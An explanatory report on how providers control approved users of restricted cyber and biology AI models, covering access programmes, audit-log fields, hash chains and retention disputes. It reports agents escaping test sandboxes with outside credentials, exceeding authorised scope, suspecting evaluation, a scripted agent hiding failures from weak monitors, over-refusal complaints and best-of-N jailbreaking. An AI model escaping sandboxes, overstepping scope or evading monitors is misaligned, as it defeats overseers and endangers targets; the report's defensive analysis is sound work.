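# Logging, information sharing and automatic suspension as safeguards for high-risk use of restricted AI models

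## Restricted models and why access to them is monitored

A restricted model is an AI model, or a less guarded mode of one, that only approved users may use. The provider, the company that develops the model and controls access to it, restricts access because the model's abilities can be used to protect people or harm them. For example, a model that can find an unknown flaw in a web browser and write an exploit for it (code that uses the flaw to break in) helps the browser's maker repair the product, but it helps a thief just as much. Similarly, a detailed answer about how a virus infects cells could help a vaccine laboratory or someone who wants to spread disease.

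Providers deal with this through trusted access. Applicants tell the provider who they are, where they work and what they want the model for. If the provider approves them after checking this information, it either gives them access to the restricted model or lets an ordinary model refuse fewer of their requests. Logging, information sharing and automatic suspension therefore apply to people the provider has already decided to trust. These users are still monitored because approval turns off safeguards that would otherwise apply to them.

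### What approval switches off

An ordinary commercial model has two layers of protection against dangerous requests. Developers train the model to decline them, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that screen traffic and block what looks risky. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the classifiers on Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.2 block exploit writing, penetration testing (a rehearsed attack on a system) and most biology research tasks. Anthropic then uses a different model to answer, Opus 4.8 for cyber requests and Opus 5 for biology.

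These layers also block legitimate users. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, August 2026) described many defenders running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic has since made Fable less restrictive. In early testing, it counted about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with version 5.2 than with 5.1. By the company's own assessment, the safeguards are as robust as before. But penetration testers still cannot do their jobs with the public model, and trusted access exists largely for them.

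### Three access programmes

In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only a small group of organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences. Launch partners in the arrangement, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 more organisations and later invited another 150, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

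Since June, Anthropic has released the restricted and public versions as a pair. Mythos 5 launched as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that want Mythos to two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The cyber programme has had three tiers since October, so that a security team can apply for the level its work needs, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Claude Enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the fixes, presumably because the product limits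 what they can do with the model.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Red adds penetration testing, exploit development and red teaming, in which a security team plays the attacker to find weaknesses. On its help page in November 2026, OpenAI set out access as follows:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
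|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, prove their identity and own a physical security key. Red is for approved businesses and requires stronger verification. Even after approval, Daybreak stays off in both tiers unless someone enables it for the request. In an organisation, an owner first decides which staff or projects may do so. OpenAI has been most careful with GPT-6 Cyber, which it released in November to select Red customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security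 Teams* reported that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework.

Google launched its Fairwind Program in September. Flynn (2026), the company's vice president for security and privacy, wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that the program had more than 650 partners and prioritized governments, operators of critical infrastructure and core technology platforms. The conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* include background checks on the applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, and they must track which employees use the model.

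Google also used Fairwind to stage the release of a general model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it withheld Argon from the public and gave it to Fairwind members first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In October it opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported. Argon is therefore no longer restricted, and Fairwind members had it only a few weeks early. Google still reserves its specialised cyber models for Fairwind partners.

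In each programme the company decides who gets access. Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, argue that private and unexplained access decisions leave parts of the infrastructure uncovered and give some firms a commercial advantage. They want public rules, including thresholds for misuse and consequences known in advance. Comcast runs communications networks and stands to gain from wider access, so its staff have an interest here. Still, their point about consequences matters for suspension, because a customer that does not know what will cut off its access cannot plan for losing it.

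### Why approval is not enough

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much a model's behaviour changes between tiers. It describes an internal test of how often OpenAI's models complete advanced cyber requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. An earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

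Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these numbers, which measure willingness to respond and are weak evidence of whether the resulting exploit works. OpenAI described Blue at the time as removing the system-level guardrails around Sol, but the rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0% because Sol's own training still led it to decline these requests. The large jump came when OpenAI trained a version to decline less. The tiers showed the same split in a later test on the RemoteExploitBench benchmark, where GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

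In one of OpenAI's examples, the prompt is a request for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied and the other models refused. A hired tester working on a client's laptop and a criminal with a stolen one could send the same prompt. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who owns the machine and what the owner agreed to, and neither fact is in the prompt.

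When a model no longer refuses doubtful requests, safety depends more on controls over the user. OpenAI lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved use and legal attestations, and it acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and from misalignment (a model pursuing something its operators did not intend). Anthropic made a similar trade-off with Mythos Preview. According to *Project Glasswing*, a set of notes on the model's system card, classifiers monitor the vetted partners for misuse but do not block their exchanges, so the monitoring protects people only if someone acts on what it finds.

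OpenAI still refuses some requests from approved users, even in Daybreak Red, and it limits GPT-6 Cyber requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers think the company refuses too much. They complain that the limits on Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the guardrails from freely downloadable models. If they are right, the case for controlling users after approval is stronger, because a provider can safely refuse less only if it has another way to catch abuse.

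### Four threats that remain after vetting

The first threat is a dishonest approved user. Background checks cover only past conduct, so a person with a clean record can apply in bad faith or decide to misuse the model later. Their misuse may resemble legitimate work except for its target. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation a user holds. To apply such a rule, a provider needs to know the authorised scope, meaning the systems, tasks and people that an approval covers.

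Vetting does not stop someone who uses a vetted user's stolen credentials. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware key, a small device that a thief cannot copy by learning a password, and its account-security settings disable sign-in by password or text message. Google requires its partners to use login checks that resist phishing. These measures protect sign-in, but software often connects with an API key, a string of characters that stands in for a login and can leak from a carelessly stored file. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also accepts API requests only from approved networks.

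Approved users can also give outsiders access. An employee might lend an account to a contractor, or a company might build the restricted model into a product and sell it. OpenAI prohibits resale, proxying and any use in customer-facing services, and Google prohibits partners from sharing or selling access. These terms are hard to enforce because the account is genuine and the hardware key may be too. The customer knows who its staff are and may notice a violation before the provider does, which helps explain why Google requires partners to track employee use.

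The fourth threat can arise without anyone intending harm. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own with tools such as a browser or a command line, can exceed its authorised scope while pursuing a task set by an honest user. Anthropic tested for this in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Anthropic cautions that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did, which makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

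OpenAI reports similar progress. When it graded runs without special instructions for deployment, GPT-5.6 Cyber had overstepped its limits in 5.51% of them and GPT-6 Cyber in only 0.07%. With those instructions, OpenAI recorded no violations. International Business Times notes that independent verification of the model's results remains limited. If the 0.07% rate is accurate, a single security team would see few violations, but a provider whose customers run agents all day would see more.

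All four threats also apply to biology, where monitoring is harder. The owner of a computer system can authorise a test of it, and a reviewer can compare the target with the permission. A laboratory question has no owner who can give such permission, so a reviewer has to judge purpose from the research itself and from what the provider knows about the institution.

### From record to restoration

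Each of these threats arises, or comes to light, only after the provider has said yes. The response to them runs through five steps.

1. Record. The provider keeps an audit log, a time-ordered record of who used a model, how, and what the safeguards did. A log may hold content, meaning the prompts, answers and tool inputs, or only metadata, which is everything recorded about them, such as time and account. Without a record, an investigator cannot tell a dishonest user from the victim of a stolen key.

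2. Assess. Monitoring systems search the activity for signs of misuse, and a finding that something may be misuse is an alert. Without assessment, the log sits unread until a victim complains.

3. Suspend. When an alert meets a trigger, a condition that the provider fixed in advance, the provider reversibly withdraws access from a session, a user, an organisation or the whole model. Without suspension, an attack that the provider has already noticed carries on while its staff discuss what to do.

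4. Notify. The provider sends an incident notice, a structured report of misuse or failure, to another company, a customer or a government. Without notice, the same attacker can move to a rival's model and the people under attack may never learn of it.

5. Restore. The provider investigates, repairs what went wrong and returns access to those who should have it. Without restoration, every false positive (an alert or suspension directed at legitimate use) becomes a permanent ban, and a hospital's security team could lose its tools because its work looked like an attack.

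## What an audit log records and how its integrity is protected

When someone reports that a restricted model helped break into a server, an investigator has to establish who sent the requests, what the model did and whether the user had permission. The audit log is the main evidence for this. If it doesn't record the address of the machine under attack, the provider cannot check whether that machine was within the authorised scope.

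### The fields and the questions they answer

Logging systems typically record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. A log for a restricted model also needs to record details of the user's approval, such as their access tier, and what the safeguards did.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Verified user | Which person or credential sent the request? |
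| Organisation and project | Whose approval covered it, and for which job? |
| Model version | Which model produced the answer? |
| Access tier | Which refusals had the provider switched off? |
| Time | In what order did things happen, and does that match the victim's records? |
| Prompt and answer | What did the user ask for and get? |
| Tool calls and targets | What did the agent try to do, and to which system? |
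| Classifier results | What did the safeguards detect at the time? |
| Enforcement actions | Did the provider block, warn or suspend? |
| Human access to the log | Which employees read the record, and why? |

An audit log can easily record a tool call but omit the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on identity for AI agents from the IETF, an internet standards body. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not these details. A penetration-testing log with only those fields could record that an agent ran an exploit but not which machine it attacked.

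The log also needs evidence of permission from a source other than the agent. In Zhao's hypothetical teaching example, an agent emails a document to an outside address after its user confirms in the chat window. The agent logs the confirmation, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no permission on file that covers the email. The confirmation proves only that the chat window registered a click under that user's account. For a restricted model, the equivalent of the server's record is a reference to the scope that the client signed.

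### A sample entry

The entry below is invented. It records one step of an authorised penetration test.

```
entry          48213
time           2026-11-12 14:05:31 UTC
user           u-1907, identity verified, hardware key
organisation   Example Security Ltd
project        client test 88
authorisation  scope 88, version 2: 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255,
               9 to 20 November 2026
model          cyber-model 1.3
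access tier    penetration testing
prompt         Check whether the login flaw on 203.0.113.24 is exploitable.
tool call      exploit_check, target 203.0.113.24, port 443
tool result    login bypassed, no data read
answer         The flaw is exploitable. Install the vendor's patch.
classifier     exploit activity, severity high
enforcement    none: target and date within authorised scope
```

The classifier rated the activity as severe, but the provider took no action because the address and the date both fall within the client's permission. If the target were 198.51.100.7, the same entry would be evidence of abuse. Whoever reads the log can check an entry against the permission only if the customer has given them its scope.

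The entry has no line for human access because nobody had read the entry when the system wrote it. When a reviewer opens it, the system should record the reviewer's name and reason in a new entry and leave the original unchanged.

Commercial logs record less. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes the log format for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models. Each entry includes the time, account, region, request number, operation, model and caller's identity, as well as the prompt, the answer and the length of each. It has no dedicated fields for an access tier, a classifier result or an enforcement action. AWS fills in every field automatically except a set of optional tags, where the caller can enter details such as a team or project name. Because the caller supplies these details, an investigator would have to check them against another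 source.

### What metadata can reconstruct and what needs content

An investigator can reconstruct the pattern of use from metadata alone: when an account was active, which credential it used, which model answered, how long the exchanges were and what the classifiers flagged. This can be enough to spot a stolen API key, for example if a key belonging to a security team that works office hours in Paris is suddenly used to send thousands of requests at night from an unfamiliar network. Metadata also helps resolve billing disputes and identify which customers used a faulty model version.

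A reviewer cannot tell from metadata what the user asked for or whom the work affected. The target of an attack is normally part of a tool input, so it counts as content. A metadata-only log of a busy penetration tester's work might therefore contain hundreds of severe classifier results without showing whether the tester was attacking a client or a stranger.

A provider could expose less of a customer's work by checking each target against the authorised scope as the request arrives, recording only "inside" or "outside", and discarding the address. But without the address, nobody can repeat the check later if it was wrong or the customer disputes it. Even a complete record cannot show what a person understood when approving an action, as Zhao notes.

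### How a hash chain exposes edits

People who misuse a model and companies that fail to act on a warning both have a reason to alter the log afterwards. A hash chain makes alterations detectable by using a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same fingerprint.

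In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

In this formula, e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of text. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. The table uses invented four-character hashes, but real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Hash when written | Hash recomputed after an edit to entry 2 |
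|---|---|---|
| e_1: Test begins on 203.0.113.24 | h_1 = 7c1e | 7c1e |
| e_2: Exploit run against 198.51.100.7 | h_2 = b290 | 91a3 |
| e_3: Test ends | h_3 = 4fd8 | e05b |

Suppose the tester attacked a machine outside the scope and later changes the address in entry 2 to 203.0.113.24. A checker recomputes the chain from the start. The hash of entry 1 still matches, but entry 2 now hashes to 91a3 instead of the stored b290, which exposes the edit. If the tester also replaces the stored b290 with 91a3, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because its hash depends on entry 2's hash. To hide the change, the tester has to replace every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log.

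The idea predates AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping, and notes that Certificate Transparency has since run append-only logs at internet scale. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a version for agents that also gives every row a sequence number, so that a checker can tell a missing row from an altered one.

The same design lets the operator delete private content without breaking the chain. Each row's hash covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content, rather than the content itself. When the retention period ends, the operator erases the content and adds an entry recording the erasure. The remaining rows still verify, so an auditor can confirm whether the system allowed or refused a request after the request's content is erased.

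### What a hash chain cannot detect

If the tester in the example controls the whole log, the tester can replace b290 with 91a3 and 4fd8 with e05b, which makes the chain consistent again. The edit is then detectable only if someone else holds a copy of the original final hash, 4fd8, and compares it with the new one. Detecting that entries were cut from the end of a log requires the same comparison, because the shorter chain also verifies.

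The remedy is to store the latest hash somewhere the log's operator cannot change it. *aiAuthZ* suggests locked storage or a transparency log, which is a public record that anyone can inspect. Other designs use a time-stamping service or a blockchain. Who controls the technology matters more than which one is used. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if an append-only log runs inside the operator's own systems. The operator also has to store hashes often, because entries added since the last stored hash can still be changed without detection.

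A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that it receives all of them.

Zhao proves that signing an agent's log cannot reveal actions the agent left out. Suppose an agent sends two permitted emails and logs both. In a second scenario, it also sends a third email without permission and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both cases, so any test that uses only the log must give the same result, which will be wrong in one case unless it is "undecidable". By contrast, an investigator can prove a violation from a single authenticated action, provided the record of permissions is complete.

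Zhao also cites an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The result comes from a single recent preprint, but it is what one would expect from the proof. A hash chain also preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones.

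An auditor can find missing events by comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write. In Zhao's example, the firm's mail gateway lists four emails, while the agent's signed log lists three. The cause is still uncertain, because a person might have sent the fourth from the same account. For a penetration test, the client's server logs could serve as the second record. The provider's log has a gap here because customers often run the tools on their own machines. The provider then sees only the result that the customer's software sends back, not the effect on the target.

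### What providers and clouds offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the monitoring and control features that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock document. It appeared in September but relies mainly on copies of the companies' documentation from May, so some details may have changed.

All four can link requests to a customer's account, though their documentation varies in detail. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of prompts and responses by default and gives administrators separate audit logs. It does not publicly document how detailed the audit logs are or how far back they go. For Anthropic, Ansari cites security certifications and a privacy policy that covers identity documents, but neither describes the fields of a log.

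Google's cloud always records administrative changes, such as someone altering a permission. Its Data Access logs are off until the customer enables them for a project. Full logging of prompts and responses is also optional, and the customer pays for the storage. For models from other companies, this logging works only through a regional endpoint (the address to which software sends its requests), not the global one.

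AWS also leaves invocation logging off by default. Once a customer turns it on, it covers calls through one Bedrock endpoint but misses calls through others, including one that accepts some of the same kinds of request. A company could therefore believe its log is complete while some staff use an endpoint it does not cover. AWS requires the customer to store the log in the account it monitors, so a thief with administrator rights might be able to switch off the logging or delete the files, unless the customer copies them elsewhere.

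These defaults matter because the provider and the customer need different records. When a provider logs prompts for its own investigations, the customer does not automatically get records it can use. To find out which employee misused the hospital's access, a hospital's security team needs its own log and must have enabled it before the incident.

The integrity protections are also partial. Anthropic and Google attach cryptographic signatures to parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs the model's requests to use tools. These signatures let the provider check material that a customer sends back, but they do not let an outside auditor verify the whole sequence of an agent's actions. Ansari found no comparable signing at OpenAI or AWS.

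Ansari nevertheless rates both account-level request tracing and tool-call signing as "currently deployable", which means only that a major company already sells the underlying technology. In a separate assessment, Ansari rates request tracing as inadequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure, because that traffic never appears in the provider's logs. The ratings also involve judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the survey's 20 mechanisms and agreed with five of the ratings, but was more cautious about tool-call signing.

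### Seeing an action and being able to stop it

A complete log can explain a harmful action without preventing it. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) uses a simulation to distinguish explaining such actions from preventing them. It takes the perspective of a customer that uses another company's model and may lack access to the model's records or control over its updates.

In Lim's simulation, scripted agents handle invented payment disputes. They can recommend holding or releasing a payment, pass the case to a person, draft a report or do nothing. One agent is honest but sometimes mistaken, one is careless, and one chooses failures that are hard to see when monitoring is weak. Lim combined these three agents with 20 levels of access and 10 methods of control, such as monitoring outputs or sending suspicious cases to a reviewer. Varying the alert thresholds, review budgets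 and random seeds produced 27,000 conditions. Each condition had 50 cases, for a total of 1.35 million.

A gateway, a checkpoint that can hold or block an action before it takes effect, raised the success rate of attempts to intervene from 0.47% to 39.52%. The rate of catastrophic failures, such as a wrongly held payment or exposed personal data, fell from 5.53% to 3.13%.

Logs mainly helped investigators explain failures after they happened. Investigators could explain none of the failures without a record of inputs and outputs, 37.41% with partial logs and 78.57% with complete logs. Knowing the model version mattered even more. Investigators could explain 5.31% of failures when the provider could change the model without notice, 83.00% when it announced changes and 99.87% when the customer could keep the same version. Complete logs were also associated with a lower failure rate, 3.41% compared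 with 6.17% without logs.

These percentages do not predict what would happen in a real company. The agents are scripts rather than AI models. Lim also decided in advance what evidence would be enough to explain a failure, and the zero for missing logs may largely reflect that rule. Lim selected the 20 access levels by hand, so those with complete logs may have had other advantages. The study is better evidence for the distinction itself, which holds because a monitor that reads an action after it has happened cannot prevent it.

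The provider of a restricted model can use its servers as a gateway because every request passes through them. It can refuse a suspicious agent's next request, but it cannot reverse a command that the customer's machine has already carried out. To stop such a command before it runs, the customer needs a checkpoint between the agent and its tools.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and significant changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified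 the result.

Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover keeping the logs. The law firm Taylor Wessing says providers must keep them for at least six months. Agent Liability EU, an unofficial guide, gives the same minimum for deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system in their work.

None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An amending regulation of July 2026 set these dates. The technical standards are also unfinished. Zhao reports that in September an international standard on AI logging was in final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

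The duties will not cover every restricted model, because high-risk status under the Act depends on what a system is for, and the ability to write exploits is not enough on its own. An employer that uses an ordinary model to screen job applicants may have to keep logs, while a security firm that uses a far more dangerous model to test a client's server may not. If a customer builds a restricted model into a high-risk product, the duties apply to that product and do not affect the model's other users.

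The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Most restricted models probably exceed that. But as Ansari points out, the threshold concerns training and creates no duties for individual uses of the model. A company can therefore be subject to the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models without having to record the target of a penetration test.

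## Who keeps the records and who may read them

The content of a restricted model's log is worth stealing. A penetration tester's prompts and answers can together list a client's unrepaired flaws, with working exploits, and a laboratory's can reveal unpublished research. Customers want as few people as possible to read these records, and many have negotiated zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. But a provider that discards each request can miss some attacks, because they look harmless unless several requests are compared.

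### Four arrangements for the same content

Suppose an intruder steals an API key from a security firm. On Monday the intruder asks about a weakness in a company's software, on Wednesday about remote access, and on Friday about what security tools can detect. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a similar example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. The firm's own testers could have asked any of the intruder's questions. Whether anyone connects them depends on what happens to the questions and answers after the model responds.

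| | Provider keeps content | Nobody keeps content | Customer keeps content | Provider stores content under the customer's keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where content goes | Provider's logs | Nowhere after the answer | Customer's cloud storage | Provider's storage, encrypted |
| Who can read it | Automated checks and approved provider staff | Automated checks, during the request only | Automated checks and the customer's staff | Automated checks and people the customer authorises |
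| What the provider learns | The full conversation, if it opens the record | The result of each separate check | A category and a severity | A category and a severity |
| Who investigates an alert | Provider | Customer, if it kept its own log | Customer | Customer |

If the provider keeps the content, its software can link the three questions and a reviewer can read them. OpenAI does this by default for API customers, keeping abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days that may include prompts, responses and classifier results. The provider gets the best view of the attack, but its reviewers may also see the firm's work for clients. Anyone who breaks into the provider's systems could find many customers' secrets in one place.

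Without stored content, classifiers can still check each question as it arrives, but they cannot connect questions asked on different days. An investigator who learns of an attack a week later has only metadata, unless the firm kept its own log.

If the customer keeps the content, it stores it in its own cloud account. Automated checks scan the content there and alert the customer, whose staff can find out whether the questions came from them. The provider receives a safety signal, a short notice that gives details such as a category and severity but not the content that caused it.

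The provider can also store the content encrypted with a key the customer controls. The provider's staff then cannot read the files, and automated checks can decrypt them only while the customer allows use of the key. The customer does not have to run the storage and has less opportunity to delete a single record, though it can make all the records unreadable by withdrawing the key.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

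Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models on 9 June, when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for prompts and answers on every platform that offers these models. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the data stays with the cloud company. The rule now also applies to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The change affected only organisations that had zero data retention, and they could keep it for older models by using separate workspaces.

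Anthropic gave examples of misuse that a single request does not reveal. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also involve many requests that make sense only when viewed together. Anthropic later cited stolen credentials as another reason, because a thief's requests may stand out only when software compares them with the account's normal use.

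One reported case supports the claim that serious attacks span sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an Anthropic report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case does not show how long a provider needs to keep prompts to catch such an attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that should be 30 days.

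Anthropic says that no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after automated systems flag it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data.

Customers still objected to the rule. Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that it overrode zero-retention agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. Forrester also worried about government access to the data, because the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order. But Forrester describes the order as covering companies that share models with the government before release, so the match is weak evidence of any plan to share customers' prompts.

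Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated firms had practical objections to the company holding and reviewing their data. Adding another vendor that holds sensitive data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers lack the necessary clearance and training that the firms' own reviewers have. Help Net Security concluded that these customers accepted review but objected to Anthropic doing it.

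In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its data retention policy would be unpopular and would put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow". It still considered the policy essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Anthropic did not apply the requirement to the latest version of its Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

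### OpenAI's alternative and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's approach. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which would link interactions without letting OpenAI staff read them. The company agreed with Anthropic that some risks appear only across several interactions, and acknowledged that its existing checks for zero data retention customers looked at each interaction separately.

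For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer would hold. In both versions, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The customer investigates in its own systems and may send content to OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

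Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's blog post summarising OpenAI's implementation guide, gives more detail. The system stores an interaction if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the prompt and response, writes them to the customer's storage on Amazon S3 or Azure, and sets them to expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy. "Zero" retention therefore applies only to OpenAI, and the customer may now hold a month of records that did not exist before.

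Anthropic replied on 1 September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). EFS stores the content in the customer's cloud account under the customer's access policies, and automated systems search it for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and of stolen credentials. Anthropic said it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including eight members of a risk-management group for large US banks. Help Net Security cautioned that these were large, self-selected buyers, so their approval is weak evidence of what smaller customers want.

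Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on the public models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and it later added Fable 5.2. The offer covers only customers' internal business applications. Anthropic kept the retention rule for all the restricted Mythos models.

### What has reached customers

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September, according to Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month. The paper has evidently been published, since OpenAI's API documentation cites its Appendix A, but the documentation does not give the paper's date.

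According to OpenAI's help page from November, Private Safety Processing is no longer optional for zero-data-retention (ZDR) projects that use GPT-6 Cyber, the most dangerous model. A security firm with ordinary ZDR must therefore accept checks across its requests before it can use the model, much as Anthropic's customers had to in June, although OpenAI's staff do not get to read the content.

Anthropic launched EFS as a public beta on 23 November. The beta covers the Claude Platform (including on AWS), Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry is due to follow. When the checks find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or load into its usual monitoring software. The case doesn't include prompts or responses, so staff have to look up the conversation themselves.

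At the release, Metz reported for Bloomberg in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep prompts and responses from Mythos and Fable for 30 days. The Stack had reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Metz also reported that Anthropic, which had described flags as going directly to customers, receives an alert too but cannot open the related data.

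EFS appears to retain more data than OpenAI's system. EFS requires customers to keep their prompts and responses, whereas OpenAI's system, according to Convective, stores only interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects. OpenAI's approach creates a smaller private record, but it may miss the start of an attack. If the intruder's question on Monday raises no concern and the sample misses it, reviewers can't compare it with Friday's question.

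EFS customers can separately enable customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A customer that stores the data in its own account but does not enable fully automated review may still allow Anthropic's reviewers to see flagged content. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store, read and move the data. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for these models, told Metz that these fees would be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

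### Where software still reads the content

Both companies promise to keep content from their staff, but they don't promise to keep it from their software. The machine that runs a model normally needs the prompt as readable text (plaintext) to produce an answer, and a scanner that searches stored conversations has to decrypt them first. The customer's keys protect the content in storage, but someone else may control the machines where the software reads it.

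Who keeps the records depends on where the customer bought the service. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the EFS checks and the data stays in that company's environment. This may suit a bank that already trusts Amazon with its records. Wells Fargo's head of information security described a different arrangement, in which the bank keeps custody of the data and Anthropic runs the detection.

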